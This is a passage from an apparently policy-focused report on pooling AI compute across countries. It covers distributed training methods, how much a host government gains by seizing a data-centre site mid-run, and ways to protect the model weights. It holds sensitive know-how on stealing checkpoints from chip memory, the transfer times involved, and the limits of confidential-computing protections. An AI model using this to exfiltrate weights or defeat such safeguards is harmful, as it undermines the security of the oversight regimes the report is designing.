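The researchers then took the DiLoCo model from the end of pretraining and used ordinary training for all the later stages, but the model did not recover. They suggest that the replicas had developed incompatible internal representations and that averaging them caused permanent damage.

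If this happened in a sanctioned run, the project might discover it only after months of pretraining. But there are reasons to think the setup was at fault. Acker and colleagues report that pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher with DiLoCo than with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only about 0.045 for a model of the same size with the same number of replicas. The two studies used different text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap three or four times as large suggests poorly chosen settings. The nanochat study also used a longer interval between exchanges and a different combination of optimisers.

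Larger experiments have not reproduced the collapse. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team further trained models with five billion weights after pretraining and compared them with a model trained using ordinary data parallelism. The DiLoCo model trained without simulated hardware failures scored lower on a difficult knowledge exam (18.6 against 21.4), higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on programming. Covenant-72B also remained competent after training on conversations.

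To guard against the problem, a project could copy the model every few weeks and put the copy through a short version of the later training. This would use some extra compute, but the project would detect the damage early enough to change the settings.

### How far the largest runs fall short

Covenant-72B was the largest model trained over the internet when it appeared in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Up to 20 participants contributed to each exchange, with an average of 17. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates over ordinary internet connections for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights, was 82%.

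The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size from 2023, scored 65.6% after conventional training on almost twice as much text, and it scored higher on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models were trained on different text with different methods. Better text could hide a considerable loss from splitting the training across sites. The run is therefore only weak evidence about learning per FLOP, though it is good evidence that waiting time can be small.

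A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, the main runs compare with the example pool as follows:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Replicas | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, largest test | 10 billion | 200 billion | Up to 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion-weight test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 |
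| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Example pool | 72 trillion, 4 trillion active per token | 2,000 trillion | 2 to 23 | 5 × 10^28 |

Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 as much compute as GPT-6 Astra and 1/100,000 as much as the example run. The evidence on learning per FLOP comes only from even smaller runs, because only the first two rows are from controlled comparisons with data parallelism. The larger of these used about 1/30,000 as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's training.

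Much of this shortfall comes from a lack of chips rather than from the method, because volunteers and small companies ran the internet projects. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet was probably feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralised projects were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. A pooled regime would have the chips, and it would have far faster links than Covenant-72B's participants, whose uploads ran at no more than 110 megabits per second.

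Applying the published results to a frontier run still assumes that the loss of learning doesn't grow with model size, that settings found on small models carry over, and that errors don't build up over tens of thousands of exchanges. It also assumes that the results hold for mixture-of-experts models, like the one in the example. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained two such models, which use 2.8 and 3.8 billion weights per token, with eight replicas. Both performed about as well as they did when trained with data parallelism. This surprised the team, since each site can balance the work among experts only for its own text.

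A project could test these assumptions before committing the whole pool. Charles and colleagues needed 10^22 FLOP for their largest models, and the example pool performs that many useful operations in about two seconds. A controlled comparison at 10^25 FLOP would be hundreds of times larger than any published one. The two runs together would take the pool less than an hour if engineers could keep all the chips busy with such small models, and less than ten hours at a tenth of the speed.

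### Engineering losses and gains

Nobody has measured the engineering loss separately, but the published runs give some idea of it. Lidin and colleagues had to change their plans twice during Covenant-72B's training. Participation was lower than expected, so they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps. Later the training loss stopped improving, and they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. On a frontier run, each such problem could delay training by days while engineers worked out whether the splitting method had caused it.

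Charles and colleagues found that, for models above about 335 million weights, the best outer learning rate depended on the number of replicas and the interval between exchanges, but hardly at all on model size. Engineers could therefore find the right rate for a large model by testing small ones.

DiLoCo needs memory for an extra copy of the weights and for the outer optimiser's momentum. According to Douillard and colleagues, this adds 66% to the memory that data parallelism needs for its weights and optimiser. Because Streaming DiLoCo synchronises one fragment of the model at a time, a site can keep the extra data for the other fragments in cheaper memory outside the AI chips. The chips then need only about 2% more memory for a model with 100 billion weights.

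Loosely connected sites also handle failures better than a single campus, because a broken chip interrupts only its own replica. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated 600,000 chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 53 seconds across the cluster. That is close to the one every 46 seconds estimated for the 10-gigawatt pool. The chips did useful work 96% of the time when divided into 16 replicas, compared with 69% when run as one synchronous cluster that could continue with fewer machines after a failure.

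The simulation assumed that a cluster needs tens of seconds to reorganise after each failure, so better software would reduce the benefit of dividing the pool into replicas. Meta reports that more than 85% of training time was useful for Muse Wonder, although on fewer chips. But if synchronous training on millions of chips loses even 20% of its time to failures, a pool divided into a few replicas could gain more from the time saved than it loses in learning.

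### The same methods would help a host

A government that seizes several sites can use low-communication training too. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how inspectors could find undeclared data centres through their electricity use, simulates training runs split among separate "islands" of chips. Splitting the runs barely changed the total compute, except when there were many islands with restricted memory and slow connections. According to the study, exactly how much is lost at frontier scale is unknown.

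Under Epoch AI's rule, a host that seized three 300-megawatt sites from the example pool and ran a separate replica at each could match the sanctioned run in about 1,380 days. Dedicated fibre and synchronous training would only shorten this to about 1,170 days. Cutting the international cables would not stop the host, because it could connect the sites through its own domestic network. The regime therefore needs the national cap even if it never builds fast links between sites in the same country.

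## Do reinforcement learning and inference need a large site?

Inference needs only enough chips to hold the model, often less than a rack, and most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. A project can therefore spread much of its reinforcement learning and inference over small sites with modest network connections. For the same reason, a host that seizes a small site and has the model's weights can run the model immediately, and can train it further without the rest of the pool.

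### Generating, scoring and updating

At each step of reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at each problem in a set, a program or another model scores them, and the training software updates the weights. GRPO, a common method, compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a maths problem 16 times, gets it right four times, and earns one point for each correct answer. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the comparison contributes nothing to the update.

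Updating the model is like a step of pretraining, because the chips have to combine their gradients. But a copy of the model can generate an attempt without any data from other copies. The sites that generate attempts only have to send back the finished text and occasionally download new weights.

While new weights are in transit, the generating sites can continue with the old ones, so their attempts come from a model that is a few steps out of date. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that the model learned as well with delays of up to four steps as with none.

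### Two runs with scattered generation

In the INTELLECT-2 training run, the company Prime Intellect updated the model on one trusted cluster and let outsiders generate the attempts on their own hardware. According to Epoch AI, the outsiders contributed more than 800 machines. The run started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that its developers had already trained to reason. At each step, the machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 maths and programming problems.

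Sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In one of the two main experiments, enough checked attempts for the next update were ready about 22 minutes later. The update also took about 22 minutes. Because these stages overlapped, the chips computing the updates were rarely idle.

The model improved only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8 on the AIME 2024 maths contest and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues think a model with less previous reinforcement learning would have gained more. The run shows that chips can stay busy despite slow connections, but it is weaker evidence about how well a large model learns this way.

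A later run used a much larger model and produced larger gains. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained a model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The job used AI chips in three regions. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated attempts. They had no direct connection to the training cluster and downloaded each update from ordinary cloud storage.

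These updates were small because reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly at each step. Cursor sent just the differences from the previous version, compressed to a few gigabytes. In a 2026 talk at a conference run by AI Engineer, Nan Jiang of the cloud company Modal said a full copy of a model this size takes up about 500 gigabytes, even at 4 bits per weight.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the scores were 61.7 and 47.3. Some of this improvement came from additional pretraining on code rather than from reinforcement learning.

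A treaty project would not need to compress its updates. At 4 bits per weight, one fibre pair in the Anjana cable could carry the example pool's whole 72-trillion-weight model across the Atlantic in about 14 seconds. The text going the other way is much smaller. If all 4,096 attempts in an INTELLECT-2 step had reached the 32,000-token limit, they would have taken up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per token.

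The project also has to check that a distant site used the right model. In INTELLECT-2, each machine sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with its attempts. The trusted cluster could recalculate a sample of these records up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the text. Making the records slowed generation by about 1%. A pooled regime could use similar checks on the work a site submits, but these checks don't reveal what the site's other chips are doing.

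### How developers divide their compute

The final training run takes a small part of the compute developers spend on research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at three companies, two of them from documents published when the companies listed their shares:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
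|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, models the companies never released, and synthetic data (training text written by other models). These are estimates of spending. Final runs tend to keep chips busier than experiments do, so they probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

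The most recent figures for a frontier developer come from Anthropic. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In 2025 that share was about 40%, based on Epoch AI's estimates of $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference.

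Generating synthetic data is inference, so small sites can do it. Many experiments are also much smaller than the final run. If Anthropic divides its research spending roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, less than a tenth of its total compute spending goes to the runs that benefit most from a huge campus.

It is less clear how a final run divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that developers generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. But it later found that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It therefore attributed 18 months of progress entirely to training after pretraining. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source, reports Cursor's statement that this later training took more compute for Composer 1.5 than pretraining its base model. The blog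 says it knows of no other developer that has said this openly.

### How much of a run needs fast links?

Suppose pretraining takes a share p of a sanctioned run's compute, and reinforcement learning takes the rest. If generating attempts takes r times as much compute as updating the model, then:

share that needs fast links = p + (1 − p) / (1 + r)

INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute for inference as for training during reinforcement learning. At that ratio, a run that is half pretraining and half reinforcement learning needs fast links for 0.5 + 0.5 / 5.5, or 59%, of its compute. If pretraining takes only a fifth of the compute, the share falls to 35%.

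These percentages apply to the run as a whole. Pretraining comes first, and if it uses every site in the pool, the project still needs either fibre between the sites or a low-communication training method. A few well-connected sites could instead do the pretraining more slowly while the others generate attempts for an earlier model, produce synthetic data or serve users.

During reinforcement learning, the difference is larger. The 10-gigawatt pool would need about 1.8 gigawatts of chips for updating, and the other 8.2 gigawatts could be anywhere. If r rose to 11.5, a single 800-megawatt site could do all the updating, and this stage would need no fast links between sites.

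Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise. On hard problems most attempts fail, and the software discards any group in which every attempt got the same score. Generation also uses more chips than its share of operations suggests, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Fireworks AI's *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale* puts generation at 70–80% of the time when the stages take turns, though the company sells generation capacity and so has an interest in the figure.

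The project still has to match the generating sites to the updating site. Having too few generating sites leaves the updating chips idle, and slow delivery of weights makes the attempts more out of date. *ECHO-2* (2026) gives a rule for this. Engineers choose how many steps old the weights may be, then use the update time and the delivery time to calculate how much generating capacity they need.

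### What one site could run alone

A host with the finished weights can skip pretraining. The following estimate shows how many copies of a large model it could run at a 300-megawatt site. It assumes that:

- All 300 megawatts go to the racks, with cooling on top. At 140 kilowatts per rack, that is about 2,100 racks, each with 72 Nvidia GB300 chips and 21 terabytes of memory.
- The model has 5 trillion weights, with 280 billion active for any one token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 2.5 terabytes.
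- Each copy has a rack to itself, which leaves plenty of memory for the text it is working on.
- The site has the computing power of 270,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and this is the same ratio.
- The chips average 5% of their peak 8-bit speed. Denain and Wu use a range of 1–10% for reinforcement learning in their cost model, compared with 15–35% for pretraining.
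- Each token takes two operations per active weight, and each session (one conversation, or one agent working on a task) produces 50 tokens per second.

The site could run about 2,100 copies. Together they would produce 48 million tokens per second, enough for nearly a million simultaneous sessions, or about 450 per copy. More copies would fit in memory, but they would share the same chips, so total output would not rise much.

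The example pool's model is far larger, with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active. It takes up 36 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. With four racks per copy, the site could run about 530 copies and 67,000 sessions.

These numbers are rough. The number of sessions is proportional to the assumed speed, so it would be a fifth as large at 1% of peak and twice as large at 10%. Long documents also take up memory and slow generation. Even so, a site that would need about nine years to repeat the pool's pretraining run could have tens of thousands of agents running on the pool's model soon after the seizure. The host might use them for cyberattacks or for research into better training methods.

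### Further training at a seized site

The host can also improve the model. A typical training setup for the 72-trillion-weight model needs about 1,150 terabytes of memory, and the site's chips have more than 44,000. The host can do both the generating and the updating on the same campus, so cutting the international cables does not interrupt the work.

At 5% of peak speed, the site performs about 2.7 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, it could do 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning in about 43 days. Most of the Claude models from 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP in total.

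Useful further training can take much less computing power. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning on an existing open model with up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H100s. The 300-megawatt site has over 500 times as much computing power. *RLAX* (2025) reports that 1,024 of Google's TPU chips took less than 13 hours to raise the share of problems QwQ-32B solved within eight attempts by 12.8%. Both runs used much smaller models than a sanctioned run would produce.

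Besides chips, the host needs problems the model can't already solve, a reliable way to score the attempts, and engineers who can keep the training stable. Jaghouar and colleagues found that larger models were less stable, and that QwQ-32B became unstable earlier than a related model of the same size. They suspect QwQ-32B's previous reinforcement learning was the cause. If so, a finished model from a sanctioned run could be harder to train further than one taken straight after pretraining.

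Composer 2's results suggest that further training works best for a narrow purpose. The model improved greatly on the coding tasks Cursor cared about, but its score of 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, was close to the 73.0 that Kimi K2.5's developer reported. A host that wanted one skill, such as finding flaws in software, might get it far sooner than it could get a better general model.

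### What a cap based on pretraining misses

If negotiators set the per-site cap by catch-up time for pretraining, the cap will reflect how long a host would need to recreate the model, but not how many copies the host could run on the first day or how much it could improve them in the first few months.

The two approaches can lead to very different caps. If negotiators want a seized site to need at least a year for 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, each site could have only about 35 megawatts under the assumptions above, and a 10-gigawatt pool would need around 280 sites. The cap would be 18 megawatts if the chips reached 10% of their peak speed during this work, and nearly 180 megawatts if they reached 1%.

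A cap in H100-equivalents also doesn't account for memory. When chips generate text, their speed often depends more on how fast they read the weights from memory than on how fast they do arithmetic. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ greatly in how many sessions they can run. Inspectors would need to record the capacity and speed of the memory as well as the number and type of chips.

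No practical cap would stop a host from running a few copies of the 5-trillion-weight model, because one 140-kilowatt rack is enough to run it. Preventing this depends on denying the host access to usable weights.

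## What does a host gain, and the project lose, if a site is seized during a run?

Data parallelism puts a complete, recent copy of the model at every site. A host that seizes one small site can therefore take most of what the whole pool has produced so far, while the project loses only that site's chips. The project can avoid giving any site the complete model, but the run may then need every site, so any host could stop it.

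### What a seized site contains

With synchronous training, the sites' copies of the model are identical after every step. If the sites in the 10-gigawatt example pool used DiLoCo instead and exchanged updates every 50 steps, each would be at most about four minutes behind the others.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. To resume a run properly, engineers need the full-precision weights and the optimiser's running averages, which together take 12 bytes per weight. For the example pool's 72 trillion weights, that is about 860 terabytes, which fits in a few racks of ordinary storage.

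A rule against storing checkpoints at the sites would not be enough to protect the weights, because they are also in the chips' memory. If the host keeps the power on, its engineers can try to copy them from there. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a system in which each site also copies its updated model to its servers' ordinary memory after every step. Fully sharded data parallelism doesn't solve the problem either, because the chips at a site together still hold all of the weights.

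If f is the fraction of the run that the project has completed when the host seizes the site, the formula for catch-up time becomes:

catch-up time = (1 − f) × e × T / s

Suppose the host of an 800-megawatt site seizes it when the run is 80% complete. The site alone would need 1,250 days to do the whole run from scratch. With the checkpoint, it would need 250 days to do the last fifth. The rest of the pool would finish the run in about 23 days.

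| Run completed at seizure | 800 MW site finishes after | 300 MW site finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,250 days | 3,300 days |
| 50% | 625 days | 1,700 days |
| 80% | 250 days | 670 days |
| 95% | 62 days | 170 days |
| 100% | At once | At once |

A host that wants the model would therefore wait until late in the run. If the host had no checkpoint, eight equal sites were enough for two years of catch-up time after a 100-day run. For the same protection against a seizure 80% of the way through the run, no site could hold more than 2.6% of the pool, so the regime would need at least 39 sites. Even with a cap that strict, a host that waited until the last day would get the finished model.

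The host may not need to finish the run. Under the scaling formula from Charles and colleagues, a complete run with 80% of the compute would end with a loss only about 1% higher. A checkpoint from partway through a longer run is somewhat worse than a complete run with the same compute, because developers usually shrink the weight updates towards the end, which improves the model. But the host could do a short version of this final phase itself.

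The host could also take the checkpoint without sending soldiers. An insider could copy it while the run continued, and one fibre pair in a cable like Anjana could transmit all 860 terabytes in about six minutes. The other countries would then get no warning, although warning was half the purpose of dispersal in the 1946 plan.

The project can make the theft less useful by limiting how much training text each site holds. The last fifth of the example run uses 400 trillion tokens. If each site receives only its own share, shortly before using it, an 800-megawatt site would never hold more than a small part of that text. The host would have to reuse old text or find its own, and the resulting model would probably be worse.

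### Splitting the model between sites

The project could use pipeline parallelism between sites, so that each site holds only some of the layers and none holds the whole model. *CrossPipe* (2025), a study of training across data centres, describes the other forms of model sharding as very sensitive to slow links.

The traffic depends on how many numbers represent each token. Suppose the example pool's model uses 20,000, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens and lasts 4.8 seconds:

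- 1.1 billion tokens × 20,000 numbers × 2 bytes = 44 terabytes, or about 350 terabits
- 350 terabits / 4.8 seconds = 73 terabits per second

Each link between neighbouring sites has to carry this much in both directions. One cable like Anjana has more than six times the capacity.

The delay is also manageable in theory. If the pool divides each batch into 440 portions, later sites can start long before the first has finished. With 23 sites, filling and emptying the pipeline adds 22/440, or 5%, to the time each step takes. On a 12,000-kilometre chain, signals take 60 milliseconds in each direction, which adds another 2.5%. The splitting efficiency would be about 0.93, close to the 0.95 for synchronous data parallelism.

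This calculation assumes that every site takes the same time to process its layers, that the chips have enough memory for the extra portions in transit, and that the network loses no data. The last assumption is especially optimistic, because even slight packet loss slowed pipelines badly in the simulation by Li and colleagues.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculated that pipeline training over slow links would be "far too slow for frontier model training", but a treaty project could buy much faster links. The study also notes that pipelines do better than data parallelism when bandwidth is limited and worse when latency is high.

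The largest sharded run over the internet was much smaller than the example. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days in May and June 2026. The company divided the model into seven stages, and each machine held one. Volunteers supplied 330 machines in total, most with consumer graphics cards, and about 60 were connected at any time. Each machine needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

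Without compression, the activations for one text of 4,096 tokens would have taken over three seconds to cross a 200-megabit link. The team designed the model so that each stage could send about a hundredth as much data. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional run on H100s. Part of the loss came from an uneven workload, which left the chips in the five middle stages busy less than half the time on average. The whole run took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/30,000 of GPT-6 Astra's training.

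The compression probably made the model worse. Avraham and colleagues reported a loss only slightly higher than in a conventional run, but the model in that run had the same compression. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed models with uncompressed ones. In models of 2 and 3.5 billion weights with eight or more stages, the method used in Agora raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.45, and the gap was still growing. The paper's own method raised it by 0.24 to 0.30. For comparison, DiLoCo with four replicas raised the loss of a model with 10 billion weights by less than 0.01.

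A project with dedicated fibre would not need this compression and would avoid the loss of quality. However, nobody has published a long-distance pipeline run of that kind anywhere near frontier scale.

Sharding also makes the finished model slow to use. A model generates one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can begin. On the 12,000-kilometre chain, a token would spend about 120 milliseconds travelling to the last site and back. Each session could produce at most eight tokens per second, compared with the 50 assumed for a single site. The chips could stay busy by serving many sessions at once, but reinforcement learning on long tasks would take much longer. Letting each site generate attempts independently would be faster, but every site would again need the complete model.

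### What one part of a model is worth

A host with only part of the model has to train the rest. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how difficult this is when only a small part is missing. The DeepMind researchers trained a model, reset one layer or block to random values and retrained it. Recovering the full performance of two image-recognition models took about 40% as much training as the original run. Recovering most of the performance often took much less training.

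The 40% figure is an upper limit for those models, since the researchers tried only a few ways of retraining. If it applied to the example pool, a host that had stolen nearly the whole model would need about 500 days to retrain it at an 800-megawatt site. A host with only one of 23 parts would probably be not much better off than if it started from scratch.

A host could also collect the model's parts over time, by seizing one site and stealing from the others. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to make parts from different dates incompatible. Suppose one site doubles all the numbers it sends to the next, and the next site halves its first set of weights to compensate. The whole model works exactly as before. A week later, the sites make a similar change with a factor of five. Someone who combines the first site's old weights with the second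 site's new ones gets nonsense. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single factors, and the sites discard each matrix after applying it.

The researchers tested this by combining mismatched parts of a language model of about one billion weights. Making the combination work again took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch. In separate tests, the changes added 1.6% to training time and had no visible effect on the quality of small models. All the experiments simulated the sites on one machine.

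Long and colleagues acknowledge as a serious drawback that nobody can inspect the complete weights for safety problems if nobody has them. An international project would presumably want to inspect them. It would also need backups, and backups of all the parts from the same moment can be combined into a working model, so the project would have to store them separately or encrypt them.

### Encrypting the weights

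*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes encrypting the model weights and distributing parts to the project's nine founding members. The members could decrypt them only if two thirds agreed, an arrangement called multi-party authorisation. This safeguard is mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project, since it would have 52% of the votes and half of the computing power.

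Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since the 1970s. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random line that equals 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each country one of its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these values are enough to work out the line and therefore the key, but one value alone reveals nothing about the key. To require six of nine countries, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which the size of a country's value reveals nothing about the key.

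A divided key protects a checkpoint in storage with almost no overhead, but not during training, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the extra computation at more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. At 24 times, a 100-day run would take about six and a half years.

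Confidential computing is much faster. The hardware encrypts data in memory and on the links between chips, and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. In a pooled regime, key servers in several countries could check this record and send their shares of the key only to chips running the approved program.

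*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the best measurements of how much confidential computing slows AI jobs. It compares the same jobs with and without this protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With protection, running a model was 1–3% slower with well-chosen settings and 30–40% slower with poor ones. Training models with about 40 billion weights was 10–13% slower, entirely because the chips had to encrypt the data they sent each other. At that rate, the example pool's 105-day run would take about four months.

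Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so large runs might lose more than they found. They also assumed that the security works and measured only its overhead. A host that controls a campus can open the machines and probe the circuits for as long as it likes. A regime would have to assume that some hosts could eventually defeat the protection. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* said that using such hardware to share control of a model was still hypothetical.

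The chips also keep any key they already have when the site is seized, so the approved program would have to erase the key and the weights whenever it lost contact with the other countries. A broken cable could then wipe a site by accident, and the project would have to restore it from a copy elsewhere.

Even if encryption works perfectly, the host still has the chips. It can wipe them and start its own run, so the catch-up time goes back to 1,250 days for an 800-megawatt site.

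### What the project loses

If every site has a full copy of the model, the project loses very little. Suppose the pool has eight equal sites and one drops out. The other seven do an eighth less work per day, so the rest of the run takes 8/7 as long:

delay = (1 − f) × T / 7

Losing one of the eight sites delays a 105-day run by 15 days if it happens at the start, about a week if it happens halfway through, and three days if it happens when the run is 80% complete. These figures assume that the remaining fibre still connects the other seven sites. The host, with an eighth of the pool, would need 160 days to finish the run from an 80% checkpoint.

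Synchronous training software normally stops when a participant disappears, so engineers would have to restart it with the remaining seven sites. Decoupled DiLoCo needs no restart, because its central program gives an absent site a weight of zero and can continue with an update from just one site.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that frequent failures also did little harm to the finished model. With eight replicas and simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, a model with five billion weights averaged 69.8 on text, the same as without failures, and its image score fell from 58.8 to 58.6.

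In that test, the failed chips came back after a while. In another experiment, which is more like losing whole sites, the team trained a model with two billion weights on four permanent replicas and repeatedly added up to twelve more, which later left. The final text score was 60.7, compared with 60.6 for four replicas throughout. Losing three quarters of the replicas did no measurable harm, although the total amount of training was the same in both cases.

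A site that keeps disconnecting and returning may do more damage than one that leaves for good, since it comes back with an outdated copy of the model. In simulations with four sites, Reddy measured how much the final loss rose when each site missed some of the exchanges:

| Exchanges missed | Short outages | Long outages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| 10% | +2.4% | +3.8% |
| 21–25% | +6.7% | +15.9% |

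These results are for Reddy's toy network, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. His small language model was less sensitive early in training. Missing 20% of exchanges raised its loss by about 2%, whether the outages were short or long, but he ran each case only once.

A hostile host could therefore do more harm by switching its connection on and off than by leaving it off. The project can respond by excluding the site. In Agora, a machine that failed in two of three consecutive exchanges removed itself from the run. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the exchanges, but recovered fully once the failing machines were gone.

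Sharded training is more fragile, because if each of the eight sites holds a different eighth of the model, losing one stops the run. Agora survived the sudden departure of many volunteers because several machines held copies of each stage of the model. Its training loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

Without a copy of the missing part, the project would have to retrain it. Suppose this takes 40% as much training as the run has had so far, as in the image models that Martic and colleagues tested. If the project loses a site 80% of the way through the run, the other seven need 38 days to repair the model and another 24 to finish the run. The total delay is about 41 days, compared with three if the project had a copy. This estimate is rough, because an eighth of a large language model may be much harder to replace than one layer of a small image model. It suggests that a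 single host could delay a sharded run but might not be able to end it.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the central program holds the current version of the whole model on ordinary processors, so a host that seized the building where it runs could obtain the model without seizing any AI chips. The program can be split across several machines, so a project could spread the pieces over several countries and keep a backup of each.

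### Who can stop the run, and who can continue alone

If the run needs every site, each host can stop it. This gives a small country real influence over a project that larger ones dominate, but it also lets any host government threaten to stop the run unless its demands are met. If the run can survive the loss of a site, no single host has this power, but the remaining countries can also expel a member they disagree with and finish the model without it. The run is more likely to survive a loss if sites hold full copies of the model than if the model is sharded across them.

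Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, raise a related concern about decentralised training, where volunteers contribute chips and no central party is in charge. Such a network can reorganise itself when machines fail, so a government has no obvious place to intervene to stop a dangerous run. A pooled regime would have a central coordinator, but the same tolerance of failures would make it harder for a worried host to stop a run.

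Forethought's plan would put half of the computing power in the United States. If every site held a full copy of the model and the United States seized its half when the run was 80% complete, it could finish training alone in about 40 days, compared with 21 for the whole project. If the model were encrypted and the encryption worked, the United States would need the keys of five other founding members. The plan would also give every founding member a switch to turn off the data centres.

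Splitting a key lets negotiators choose a point between the two extremes. If any k of n parties can unlock the model, then k parties can continue without the rest, and n − k + 1 parties can stop the run by refusing. If the threshold is six of nine members, any six can exclude the other three, and any four can block the project. Raising the threshold to eight would let any two members block it. Splitting the key works only if the encryption holds, because a host that can read the weights in its own chips does not need anyone's key.

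A regime that distrusts encryption can make a similar choice through the placement of the parts. Suppose eight sites form a ring and the model has eight parts. Each site holds its own part and, if the project wants more copies, the parts of the next sites around the ring:

| Copies of each part | Share of the model at each site | Number of sites the run can always lose | Fewest sites that can hold the whole model |
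|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | All | 7 | 1 |

With two copies of each part, no single host can stop the run or take more than a quarter of the model. The order of the sites also matters. If two rival blocs with four sites each occupy opposite halves of the ring, each holds only five of the eight parts, so neither can simply continue without the other. Any two neighbouring sites can still stop the run together, because they hold the only copies of one part.

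This arrangement would need two kinds of traffic between sites, activations for the pipeline and updates to keep the copies of each part the same. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses both. Large clusters each hold a complete copy of the model, groups of smaller participants each split a copy among their members, and all the copies occasionally exchange compressed updates. A pooled regime could use only split copies, for example one across sites in North America and another across sites in Europe. No site would then hold the whole model, and the run could continue after the loss of any one site. But each continent would hold a complete copy and could continue the run without the other.

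## Can large jobs be made possible only across several sites?

A regime can arrange its equipment so that large jobs normally need several sites. Given time, a host that controls a campus can probably undo most of these arrangements, but not the per-site cap on chips, because rewiring doesn't add chips.

A regime can limit the number of chips at a site, the connections between them or the permission to use them, and it can combine these limits.

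### A cap on chips per site

Under a simple cap, inspectors count the chips at each site, and fast fibre connects the sites. No technical barrier stops a site from starting a large job alone, but the job would take years to finish. The sanctioned run's only loss comes from splitting the work across sites, and is about 5% in the 10-gigawatt example pool if all the sites are on one landmass.

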